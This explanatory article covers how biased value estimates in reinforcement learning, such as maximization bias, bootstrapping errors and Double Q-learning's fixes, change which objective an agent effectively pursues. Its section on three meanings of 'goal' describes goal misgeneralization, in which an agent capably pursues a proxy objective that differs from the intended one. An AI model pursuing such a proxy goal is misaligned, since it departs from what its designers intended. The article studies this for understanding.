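# How biased value estimates shape what reinforcement learning agents pursue

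## Value estimates, bootstrapping and three meanings of "goal"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, places it among the methods for sequential decision making, where each choice affects the situations the agent faces later. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models.

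Many reinforcement learning agents choose actions using a learned estimate of future reward rather than the reward itself, and they train that estimate partly on other estimates of the same kind. If these estimates consistently err in one direction, the agent can come to behave as if its designer had specified a different reward. A very small example can introduce the concepts involved.

### A corridor with two exits

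A simple example environment has five squares in a row. The outer two are exits, and the three between them are numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. The agent starts in square 2 and moves one square left or right at each step. It gets a reward of 4 for reaching the left exit, 10 for reaching the right exit, and 0 for every other step. Reaching either exit ends the episode. Researchers call environments like this gridworlds, though most have more than one row.

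The square where the agent stands is the *state*, its move is the *action*, and the payment is the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives each action a probability in each state. Later rewards usually count for less than early ones: every step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. The sum of the discounted rewards from some moment onward is the *return*:

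Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

With γ at 0.9, walking straight right from square 2 gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and walking straight left gives 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The right-hand form of the equation, which matters most for what follows, expresses the current return as one reward plus the discounted return from the next step.

V(s) stands for the return to expect from state s, and Q(s, a) for the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Both depend on how the agent acts afterwards. If it acts as well as possible, the true values of Q in the corridor are these:

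| Square | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 7.29 | 9 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 10 |

The value of 7.29 is for an agent that steps left from square 2, turns round and walks to the right exit, which delays the reward of 10 by three steps. In square 1, moving left gives an immediate reward of 4 and moving right gives none, but moving right has the higher value, which shows how reward and value differ. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, treat reward as primary and value as secondary, a prediction of reward, but they point out that agents choose by value. Values are also much harder to determine, they add, because the environment gives rewards directly while the agent has to keep re-estimating values from experience.

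Textbooks use "value function" both for the true expected return and for an agent's learned estimate of it. Only the estimate can be wrong, so from here on "value function" means the estimate, and "true value" means the true expected return.

### A guess from a guess

The usual way to learn these numbers is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, set out as a general method of prediction. In its simplest version, TD(0), the agent moves from state s to state s′, receives reward r and makes this update:

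V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The expression r + γV(s′) is the target. The whole bracket is the *TD error*, and the step size α sets how much of it the update removes. The *Bellman error* is the average TD error over everything that could happen next.

Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.5, and the policy always moves right. In the first episode the step from 2 to 3 changes nothing, since both estimates are 0. The step from 3 to the exit does:

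V(3) ← 0 + 0.5 × [10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 5

In the second episode the agent again steps from 2 to 3 and again receives nothing, but this time the estimate for square 2 moves:

V(2) ← 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0] = 2.25

The 5 in the second update is the agent's own unfinished estimate for square 3, where the true value is 10, rather than a reward from the corridor. *Bootstrapping* means using one value estimate in the target of another, which Sutton and Barto describe as learning "a guess from a guess". It is unrelated to statistical resampling, which has the same name.

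In Monte Carlo learning, the agent waits until the episode ends and then moves each state's estimate towards the return that actually followed it, so it doesn't need the guess. The return from square 2 is 9 in both episodes, so the first episode already moves the estimate to 0 + 0.5 × (9 − 0) = 4.5, and the second moves it to 4.5 + 0.5 × (9 − 4.5) = 6.75. After the same two episodes, TD(0) had reached only 2.25.

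The corridor has involved no chance so far, which favors Monte Carlo. Suppose instead that the agent tosses a coin at every step to choose its direction. Three runs from square 2 may now return 9, 3.6 and 7.29. Over many runs, the average return approaches the true value under this policy, about 5.3, but any single return may be far from it. This scatter is variance. The TD target varies less, because it depends on a single toss. If the estimates for squares 1 and 3 are right, it is either 3.9 or 6.6. Raising the estimate for square 3 by 2 raises half of all TD targets for square 2 by 1.8, so the average target becomes 0.9 too high. This error is *estimation bias*, and it will not average out over more tosses while the estimate for square 3 stays the same. The bias is called optimistic when estimates are too high and pessimistic when they are too low.

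There are good reasons to accept some bias. Sutton and Barto give a dataset of eight episodes for which Monte Carlo and TD produce different value estimates. Seven episodes begin in state B and end at once, six with reward 1 and one with reward 0. The eighth begins in state A, passes to B with no reward, and ends with no reward. Both methods estimate the value of B as 3/4. Monte Carlo estimates the value of A as 0, since the one episode from A returned 0. TD, run over the data until its estimates settle, gives A a value of 3/4, because A led to B. This is the better forecast if what happens after B does not depend on how the agent got there. If it does depend on that, bootstrapping can mislead. Sutton gives the example of a game position that usually leads to a loss, but always leads to a win when the player reaches it from one particular earlier position.

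Sutton also tested the methods on a random walk much like the coin-tossing corridor, using 100 training sets of ten walks each. He varied a parameter, λ, from 0, which gives TD(0), to 1, which gives learning from complete outcomes. When the learner went over each set repeatedly until its estimates stopped changing, λ = 0 gave the smallest error. When it saw each set only once, the best λ was about 0.3. Learning from complete outcomes gave the largest error in both cases.

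In settings this simple, the bias is also temporary. For a fixed policy and a table of values, TD(0) provably converges to the true values, given enough experience and a suitable step size. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which the bias shrinks as the estimates improve and the low variance remains. But the proofs that Sutton and Barto cite cover tables and, in some cases, linear approximations. They do not extend in general to neural networks, which most current agents use.

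### Learning about one policy while following another

TD(0) as given above evaluates a policy but does not improve it. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, does both:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The new element is the maximum over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the agent steps left from square 2, where its estimate for that move is 2. In square 1 its estimates are 4 for left and 6 for right. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and with α at 0.5 the estimate rises from 2 to 3.7. The agent explores by occasionally moving at random. If it then goes left from square 1 and leaves with a reward of 4, the update is the same, because it uses the estimate of 6 for going right even though the agent went left.

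Q-learning is therefore an *off-policy* method, meaning that it learns the values of one policy (always take the action with the highest estimated value) from the behaviour of another (explore now and then). An *on-policy* method learns the values of the policy the agent is following, including its exploration. Sarsa, the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning, would have used the estimate for the move the agent actually made, giving a target of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and a new estimate of 2.8.

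The choice between Q-learning and Sarsa can change what an agent does under the same reward. Sutton and Barto compare the two methods on a gridworld with a cliff along one edge, where each step gives a reward of −1, falling gives −100, and the agent moves at random one time in ten. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off. Sarsa's values include the risk of a random step, so its agent takes a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. Neither set of values is mistaken, because Q-learning estimates the return from always taking the best action, while Sarsa estimates the return with the random moves included. A difference in behaviour is therefore not by itself evidence of a value error.

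### What an agent does with its critic

Many agents learn both a policy, called the *actor*, and a value function that helps train it, called the *critic*. People also use "critic" loosely for any learned value function. The damage a wrong critic can do depends on which of three jobs it has.

The value estimate is used most directly to choose actions. A Q-learning agent has no separate actor. Except when exploring, it takes the action with the highest Q, so only the ranking of actions within a state matters. Adding 100 to both true values in square 2 changes no decision, but adding 2 to the value of moving left, from 7.29 to 9.29, sends the agent the wrong way.

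Picking the action with the highest value is harder when actions are continuous, as with the torque on a robot's joint, because the agent cannot list them all. Designers instead train an actor by adjusting its parameters in whatever direction raises the critic's Q for the actor's actions. The common algorithms DDPG, TD3 and SAC work this way. The reward affects the actor only through the critic, so if Q is too high for some action, training pushes the actor towards that action, whether or not the agent has ever tried it.

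The mildest job is to serve as a baseline. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ directly, making an action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. Subtracting a baseline b(s), usually an estimate of the state's value, steadies the process:

θ ← θ + α [G − b(s)] ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction that most increases it. Suppose an agent in square 2 goes left or right with equal probability and then keeps going, for a return of 3.6 or 9 respectively. A single number controls its preference for right over left, and the gradient for that number is +0.5 after a move right and −0.5 after a move left. With a sensible baseline of 6, a move right changes the preference by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a move left by −0.5 × −2.4 = 1.2 (leaving out α), an average of 1.35 towards the right. With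 a baseline of 20, which is far too high, the changes are −5.5 and +8.2, but the average is still 1.35. The action probabilities always sum to one, so the baseline's effects on the two changes cancel on average. A wrong baseline therefore makes learning noisier but does not bias the average update.

This protection ends when the critic's estimate also replaces part of the return. In a one-step actor–critic method, r + γV(s′) replaces G. Suppose the critic correctly values square 3 at 10 but wrongly values square 1 at 12. Moving left now scores 10.8 against 9 for moving right, and the average update becomes 0.45 towards the left. Sutton and Barto make the same distinction, noting that a value function used only as a baseline adds no bias, while bootstrapping does. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method with a state-value critic, commonly falls between baseline-only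 use and one-step bootstrapping, with a setting like λ that controls how much the critic's estimates replace observed rewards.

### Three things called the agent's goal

In ordinary speech the agent in the corridor "wants" to reach the right exit. That can mean at least three things.

"Goal" can refer to the *specified reward*, meaning the rewards the designer wrote down: 10 on the right and 4 on the left. Sutton and Barto use the word this way. Their reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical signal. They also warn that the signal must match what the designer wants. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game. Such a mismatch is called *reward misspecification*.

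"Goal" can also mean the *implied reward*, the reward function for which the agent's learned values would be exactly right. Suppose the agent overestimates the value of the step to the left exit as 12 instead of 4, and all its other estimates are consistent with that number. Its values would then be correct for a corridor identical to this one except that the left exit gives a reward of 12.

Finally, "goal" can refer to the *behavioural objective*, the reward that the agent's conduct appears to optimize. The term comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). They infer the objective from the agent's behaviour, first asking whether its path is more probable for some reward-seeking agent than for a fixed policy with no goal, and then which rewards would best explain the path. Often several rewards fit, because an agent that values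 the left exit at 11 walks the same way as one that values it at 12.

This notion is useful only if behaviour in new situations follows a pattern, which it sometimes does. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. For each agent, they fitted a score for every object using three quarters of the pairs. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences between objects.

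In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent capably pursues a wrong objective in new conditions. This can happen even if the training reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from misspecification because a misgeneralizing agent does badly on the reward as written, while an agent with a misspecified reward does well on it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the problem to proxy goals, which call for much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but different behaviour later.

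Neither definition mentions value estimates, and the three senses of "goal" need not change together. Langosco and colleagues found an agent whose actor and critic had learned different proxies. The effect of an error is easy to work out in the corridor, where the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. The table shows the effect of raising the estimate for stepping to the left exit while keeping the other estimates consistent with it. The specified reward is the same in every row.

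| Estimate for the left exit | Implied payment there | Squares from which the agent goes left | Reward collected from square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 4 | none | 10 |
| 6 | 6 | none | 10 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 1 and 2 | 4 |

An error of 2 changes the implied reward but not the agent's behaviour. An error of 5 changes behaviour only in a square that the agent never enters when it starts from square 2. An error of 8 makes the agent miss the better exit, at least until repeated rewards of 4 bring the estimate back down. Real agents have millions of states, critics used for purposes other than choosing actions, and unintended errors. For them too, the question is when a consistent error in value changes the implied reward and the behavioural objective while the specified reward stays fixed.

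## How choosing the highest estimate creates optimism

The overestimates in the corridor were deliberate, but Q-learning also produces overestimates on its own. This happens even when it starts from estimates that are right on average, because its target uses the highest estimated value in the next state. Researchers call this *maximization bias*.

### Why the highest of several estimates is too high

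Suppose two actions are both truly worth 10, and the agent's estimate of each is equally likely to be 9 or 11, independently of the other. Each estimate is right on average. The higher of the two is 9 only when both are 9, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is 11. It therefore averages 10.5, which is 0.5 too high.

The argument works for any number of actions. Call the estimates X₁ to Xₙ. However the errors fall, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for any particular action i, so its average is at least as high too. That is true of every action, including the best one:

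E[maxᵢ Xᵢ] ≥ maxᵢ E[Xᵢ]

If the errors average zero, the right-hand side is the true value of the best action. The left-hand side is larger whenever random errors can give another action a higher estimate than the best one, and otherwise the two sides are equal.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much larger. They had neural networks in mind, which generalize from the states they have seen to similar ones and so get many values slightly wrong. Their lemma assumes n actions with the same true value and independent errors, each uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. On average, and before discounting, the highest estimate is then too high by

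ε (n − 1)/(n + 1)

The formula follows from treating the n errors as random points on a line from −ε to ε. These points cut the line into n + 1 pieces, each with an average length of 2ε/(n + 1). The highest error is one piece below the top of the line, so its average value is ε − 2ε/(n + 1), which simplifies to the formula.

With five actions, the highest estimate is too high by an average of two thirds of ε, the largest possible error. If each action is worth 10 and ε is 3, the highest estimate averages 12. With γ at 0.9, the Q-learning target is then 1.8 too high on average.

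Choosing the highest estimate can create optimism even when the errors are not random or independent. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, considered m equally good actions whose estimation errors sum to zero, with a mean squared error of C. They proved that the highest estimate must be at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. For example, if the errors are +0.5 on four actions and −2 on a fifth, C is 1 and the highest estimate is 0.5 too high, which is the minimum. The result holds whether the errors come from noisy rewards or from a partly trained network, and every agent's estimates are inaccurate while it is learning.

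### What makes the bias larger or smaller

When all actions are equally good, doubling every error doubles the bias. Adding actions also increases the bias, because each one is another chance of a large positive error. The table gives the average overestimate for two kinds of independent error.

| Equally good actions | Uniform errors between −1 and 1 | Normal errors with standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
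| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 2.51 |

If the errors are uniform and no estimate can be more than 1 too high, the bias can't exceed 1. With normal errors the bias has no upper limit, but it grows slowly as the number of actions increases.

The bias is smaller when the actions' true values differ more. In the example with two actions, if the second is worth 9 instead of 10, its estimate is 8 or 10. The higher estimate then averages 10.25, and the bias halves to 0.25. If the second action is worth only 8, its estimate never exceeds 9, the lowest estimate for the first, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected a large bias in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and a small one in games where few moves are any good. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025)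 reports that, in experiments in a small environment, the bias grew with the noise and shrank when the rewards for two competing actions were further apart.

Decision analysts call the same effect the *optimizer's curse*, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which studied people who rank alternatives by estimated value and pick the top one. In one of its examples, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth 0 and the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, as in the table, so the decision-maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated numbers in 2007, but the disappointment still fell as the true values moved further apart.

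A decision-maker who picks an overrated project finds out what it was worth, but a Q-learning agent uses an inflated estimate of an action's value to train other estimates, often before it has tried that action again.

### Losing bets that look better than leaving

Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) showed how large this optimism can become by applying Q-learning to roulette. The player has 171 actions: 170 different one-dollar bets, and leaving the table. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents on average and returns the player to the same state. Leaving ends the game with a reward of 0, so it is the best action. The discount factor was 0.95, and the program updated its value estimates for all 171 actions in each trial.

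After 100,000 trials with a step size of 1/n, where n counts the updates so far, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a step size of 1/n^0.8, which shrinks more slowly, it valued the bets at between $9.58 and $9.64. In either case, an agent that chose the action with the highest estimated value would keep betting forever.

A dollar bet on a single number pays $36 if the number comes up, so one early win raises the estimate for that bet far above its true value. Every bet leads back to the same state, so the highest estimate enters the target for all of them. Suppose that estimate is $10. A different bet that has just lost its dollar gets a target of −1 + 0.95 × 10 = $8.50, which makes the loss look like a good result. The bias therefore raises the estimated value of every bet, even though bets lose money on average. Leaving is the only action that doesn't lose money,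 but its value stays at 0 because it has no next state.

Further trials correct this very slowly. Once all the bets have about the same inflated value Q, their average target is roughly −0.05 + 0.95Q, only about 5% below Q, and each update removes less of that difference as the step size shrinks. Q-learning with a table provably converges to the true values, but here 100,000 updates of every action were far too few.

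Some optimism is useful in reinforcement learning, and designers often give untried actions high initial values so that the agent will explore them. Van Hasselt distinguishes that technique from the roulette result, where the agent overestimated actions it had already tried 100,000 times each.

The program in the roulette experiment updated every action regardless of its value, so the experiment measured values rather than behaviour. Sutton and Barto give an example in which the agent acts on its estimates. The agent starts in state A, where moving right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Moving left also gives a reward of 0 but leads to state B. B offers several actions, and each ends the episode with a random reward from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and variance 1. Going left therefore loses 0.1 on average. But after a few tries, at least one action in B usually has a positive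 estimate, and the agent uses the highest estimate in B to update its estimate for moving left.

The agent explores by moving at random one time in ten, so with correct values it would go left 5% of the time. At first, Q-learning goes left much more often than right. Even late in training, it goes left about five percentage points more often than it should. The step size is fixed at 0.1, which keeps the estimates fluctuating.

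Waltz and Okhrin, in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022), repeated the example 100,000 times with eight actions in B. They also tried a version of Q-learning that doesn't rely on the highest estimate alone, but uses a statistical test to find which other estimates can't be reliably distinguished from it. With a significance level of 0.10 or lower, this agent chose left nearly as rarely as it should. This fits the explanation, because only the treatment of the highest estimate had changed and the rewards were the same.

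### Choosing with one table and evaluating with another

In ordinary Q-learning, the same estimate decides which action looks best and says how good it is. A lucky error therefore counts twice: it gets the action chosen, and it inflates the value. Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and separates the two jobs. One step goes like this:

1. The agent chooses an action a in state s using both tables, for instance by averaging them, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
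2. It picks one table at random to update. Suppose it picks Q_A.
3. It finds the action a* with the highest value in s′ according to Q_A.
4. It looks up the value of a* in Q_B and makes the update

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [r + γQ_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)]

When the agent picks Q_B instead, the tables swap roles. Each table learns from different experiences, so luck that inflates an action's estimate in one table usually doesn't inflate it in the other. In the example with two actions worth 10, the first action may score highest in table A because its estimate there happens to be 11. Table B's estimate for that action is still equally likely to be 9 or 11, so the value used in the target averages 10, the correct value.

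The method can give estimates that are too low when the actions are not equally good. Suppose again that the actions are worth 10 and 9, and that each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. A quarter of the time, table A has 9 for the better action and 10 for the worse one, so the agent picks the worse one. Table B then gives an unbiased estimate of the worse action's value. The double estimate therefore averages 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 9 = 9.75, which is 0.25 too low, whereas the ordinary maximum was 0.25 too high. Van Hasselt proved more generally that if the two sets of estimates are independent and unbiased, the double estimate is never too high on average, and it is too low whenever the first set has some chance of picking an action that is not among the best.

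In roulette, where nearly all bets have the same expected loss, Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster than Q-learning and did not significantly underestimate them. Van Hasselt also tested both methods in a small gridworld where every step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random. Double Q-learning collected much more reward per step, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the best value in the starting state was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's. It evidently earned more because it ranked its actions better, even though its value estimates were still wrong.

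### The same bias in neural networks

These examples all have noisy rewards and small tables. The evidence that the bias also matters for neural networks came from Atari games. DQN, introduced in 2015, combines Q-learning with a deep neural network and learns to play from screen pixels. To stabilize training, it computes targets with an older copy of the network, which it refreshes every 10,000 steps. Double DQN, from Van Hasselt and colleagues, changes only how the target is computed. The current network chooses the action, and the older copy estimates that action's value.

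"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" measured the bias by comparing the average value estimate with the discounted return that the trained agent collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, even though the games were deterministic and so random rewards could not have caused the bias. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply during training. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the returns. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over the 49 games was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN.

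But results varied considerably between games. The score on Asterix rose from 70% to 180%, while the score on Centipede fell from 63% to 21%. In Pong, DQN played optimally despite slightly overestimating values. As in the corridor, overestimates don't change the agent's decisions if the ranking of actions stays the same.

Double DQN only partly separates choosing from evaluating, because the older copy is a recent version of the same network and shares many of its errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reports that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. The paper's algorithm, which is closer to the original Double Q-learning, trains two value functions that evaluate each other's choices. Each function learns from its own samples of the agent's stored experience, though the two share most of one network. Compared with Double DQN, the algorithm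 overestimated less in 42 of the 57 games and played better in 47. Its overall score, averaged over the middle half of the results, was 31% higher.

Further separation reduced overestimation more but did not improve play. With two entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the overall score was 23% above Double DQN's rather than 31%. In a smaller set of 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each of the separate networks its own store of experience. Overestimation fell again, and performance became substantially worse. One possible reason is that each network then has less data to learn from. The size of the bias is thus a poor guide to how well an agent plays, since the changes that reduce it also affect the rest of the learning process. (TD3 and SAC, the algorithms for continuous actions, commonly use another remedy and take the lower of two critics' estimates.)

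### Uneven optimism

Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, calculated how slowly the bias disappears in a problem much like Sutton and Barto's. A move leads to a state with k actions, all with normally distributed rewards of the same mean and standard deviation σ. After N tries per action, spread evenly enough, Q-learning overestimates the value of that move on average by at least

γσ √(ln k) / (1.48 √N)

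where 1.48 is the rounded value of √(π ln 2). With ten actions, a standard deviation of 1, 100 tries each and γ at 0.9, the overestimate is at least 0.09. Halving this bound takes four times as many tries. Unlike Thrun and Schwartz's lemma, which takes the size of the errors as given, the formula derives them from the noise in the rewards and the amount of experience.

The bias is seldom the same for all actions, because some have noisier returns than others. Suppose the agent can choose between a move that leads to steady rewards and one that leads to noisy rewards with a slightly lower mean. The noisy move gets the larger overestimate and may look better for a long time. Döring and colleagues built a gridworld that is difficult for both Q-learning and Double Q-learning, with a decoy goal and a noisy region where rewards are low. Q-learning overestimated the moves into the noisy region and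 spent much of its time there. Double Q-learning strongly underestimated values where the available actions differed in quality. Döring and colleagues' own algorithm mixes the two methods, relying more on Double Q-learning for actions whose returns vary more than those of the alternatives, and its estimates in this gridworld were much less biased.

Whether an uneven bias changes a decision depends on its size relative to the gap between the actions' values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the example of a maintenance manager who can keep or replace a bus engine. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1 per period, and half the time the engine moves to high mileage. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and it stays at high mileage. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and returns the bus to low mileage. With γ at 0.9, replacing a high-mileage engine is worth 4.3103 and keeping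 it is worth 4.0793, a gap of 0.2310.

The survey then adds independent normal errors to both estimates and calculates how far the higher one exceeds 4.3103 on average.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Average overestimate | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.0330 | 14.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.0782 | 33.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.1815 | 78.6% |

When the errors are ten times larger, the bias grows from negligible to almost as large as the difference in value between the right decision and the wrong one. Errors of 0.5 are not extreme here, since they are only about an eighth of the size of the values.

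The overestimate favors keeping a high-mileage engine over replacing it. Keeping the engine leads back to high mileage, where the bias is 0.1815, so its next target is 0.9 × 0.1815 = 0.163 too high on average. Replacing it leads to low mileage, where the gap between the two actions is 1.0345. If the errors there are just as large, the bias in that state is only about 0.023, which adds 0.020 to the target for replacing. Replacing the engine still comes out ahead after this one update, but its expected lead is about 0.09 instead of 0.23.

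## How bootstrapping spreads and enlarges an error

Bootstrapping carries an inflated estimate for one state into the targets of every state that leads to it, and those updates may add errors of their own. The size of the total error depends mainly on the discount factor and on whether the errors have the same sign.

### Adding up the errors along a path

Take a fixed policy, and write v(s) for the true value of state s and V(s) for the estimate. Counting the Bellman error as the estimate minus its average target, the reverse of the TD error, makes it positive when the estimate is too high for its target:

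ε(s) = V(s) − E[r + γV(s′)]

True values match their targets exactly, so v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

V(s) − v(s) = ε(s) + γ E[V(s′) − v(s′)]

The value error in a state is its own Bellman error plus the discounted value error of the next state. The same is true of the next state, and of the one after it, so

V(s₀) − v(s₀) = E[ε(s₀) + γε(s₁) + γ²ε(s₂) + …]

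This has the form of a return, with Bellman errors in place of rewards. It holds exactly for any estimates.

In the corridor, suppose the policy always moves right and the estimate for square 3 is 12 instead of 10. If the other estimates are consistent with it, square 2 gets 10.8 instead of 9 and square 1 gets 9.72 instead of 8.1. The single Bellman error at square 3 thus produces value errors of 2, 1.8 and 1.62, which shrink with distance from the exit. Now suppose every update adds 0.5 to its target, as maximization bias might. The value errors in squares 3, 2 and 1 become 0.5, 0.95 and 1.355, which grow with distance from the exit.

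On an infinite path, a constant error b per update adds up to b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1 − γ). Errors with random signs mostly cancel. If each error is independent and equally likely to be +b or −b, the typical size (root mean square) of the total is only b/√(1 − γ²). The table shows both totals for b = 1.

| Discount factor | Same sign, 100 steps left | Same sign, no end | Random signs, no end |
|---|---|---|---|
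| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 63 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 95 | 1,000 | 22 |

Whether an error of 100 is large depends on the true value. If an agent earns 1 at every step forever, the true value is 1/(1 − γ), so an error of 0.1 per update makes the estimate 10% too high whatever the discount factor γ. Tasks with a single distant reward are more vulnerable. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 10 that is 500 steps away gives a true value of 0.07, and an error of 0.1 per update adds 9.9 to the estimate.

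Errors can all have the same sign for reasons other than taking a maximum. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that shrinks all its estimates towards zero in a task where every reward is negative, so that every estimate is higher than its target. The paper also points out that errors accumulate only if they persist. A table trained to convergence has no Bellman errors left to add up, but a network may be unable to represent the right values, or training may stop too early. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, explains that more data averages out noise in rewards but does not help when the network cannot represent the target.

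### What acting on wrong values can cost

Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, limited the damage for an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate. If no estimate of Q differs from the optimal value by more than ε, where ε is now a single number for the largest value error, the agent's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

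2ε/(1 − γ)

The agent chooses a worse action over the best one only if the worse action's estimate is at least as high. Since each estimate is off by at most ε, the worse action's true value can be at most 2ε lower. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, so the bound is the discounted sum of these losses, 2ε/(1 − γ). For an agent that has the true rewards and transitions and estimates only state values, the bound is slightly lower, 2γε/(1 − γ).

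An example with one state and two actions shows that losses this large are possible. Working earns a reward of 1, idling earns 0, and both return the agent to the same state. With γ at 0.99, working is worth 100 and idling is worth 99, because an agent that idles once can still work from the next step on. If the agent underestimates working and overestimates idling by just over 0.5 each, idling looks better. The agent then idles forever and collects 0 instead of 100, which is the loss the bound allows for errors of 0.5.

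But most errors do far less harm than the worst-case bound allows. In the corridor, overestimating the left exit by 8 reduces discounted return by at most 5.4, while the bound allows a loss of 160. Overestimating it by 2 does not reduce the return at all, while the bound allows a loss of 40. The bound depends only on the size of the largest error, so it is the same for optimistic and pessimistic errors, and it does not show whether the ranking of actions changes or which actions change places.

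Singh and Yee add that a small loss of return can still mean failure at the task. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth about 0.00003, so an agent that never reaches it loses almost nothing by this measure. Calculating ε also requires knowing the optimal values. The largest Bellman error, δ, is easier to estimate, and ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the bound gives 2δ/(1 − γ)², or 20,000δ when γ is 0.99.

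### Why a small Bellman error can hide a large value error

Engineers can measure how far value estimates are from their targets, but usually not how far they are from the true values. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) showed that an estimate's distance from its target is a poor guide to its accuracy, because errors of the same sign in the estimate and the target cancel.

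Suppose γ is 0.99 and every estimate is 1 too high. The target is then 0.99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 0.01. If each estimate is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the value errors are just as large, but the average size of the Bellman error is about 1. Measured by Bellman error, a consistent bias therefore looks a hundred times smaller than random errors of the same size. With this γ, an average Bellman error of 1 can accompany an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

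When data is missing, value estimates can be far from the true values and still have a Bellman error of 0. Suppose a dataset contains one step from state A to state B with no reward, and nothing about what follows B. If all rewards are 0, both true values are 0. But with a discount factor of 0.99, estimates of 99 for A and 100 for B give a Bellman error of 0 on the only step in the data, and so does any other pair of numbers in the same ratio.

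Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots. They trained value functions for expert policies, using data from noisier versions of those policies. One method minimized the Bellman error directly, adjusting the estimate and its target together. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, held the target fixed while adjusting the estimate. On the least noisy humanoid robot dataset, the direct method reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.53, but its value error averaged 69% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of 138 and a value error of 3%. It was also more accurate on all 24 other noisy datasets.

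Fujimoto and colleagues found that a lower Bellman error went with a lower value error when the data came from the policy itself and the value functions were trained by the same method. But the Bellman error does not work for comparing methods or for certifying that a value function is accurate.

### A reward that raises its own target

In a table, an update changes one entry, and an error reaches other states only through their targets. A neural network offers a second route, because its states share parameters. A typical network for playing games has an encoder, which turns the screen into a list of numbers φ(s), and a separate output for each action. In the simplest case the output is linear, Q(s, a) = wₐ·φ(s), where wₐ is a list of weights for action a. If the encoder stays fixed, an update that raises Q(s, a) by 1 also raises Q(s′, a) by

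k = φ(s)·φ(s′) / φ(s)·φ(s)

If the encoder represents two successive screens almost identically, k is close to 1. The estimates for other actions do not change, because each action has its own weights. Sharing weights across screens lets an agent learn from a manageable number of screens, but it also means that an update can change its own target.

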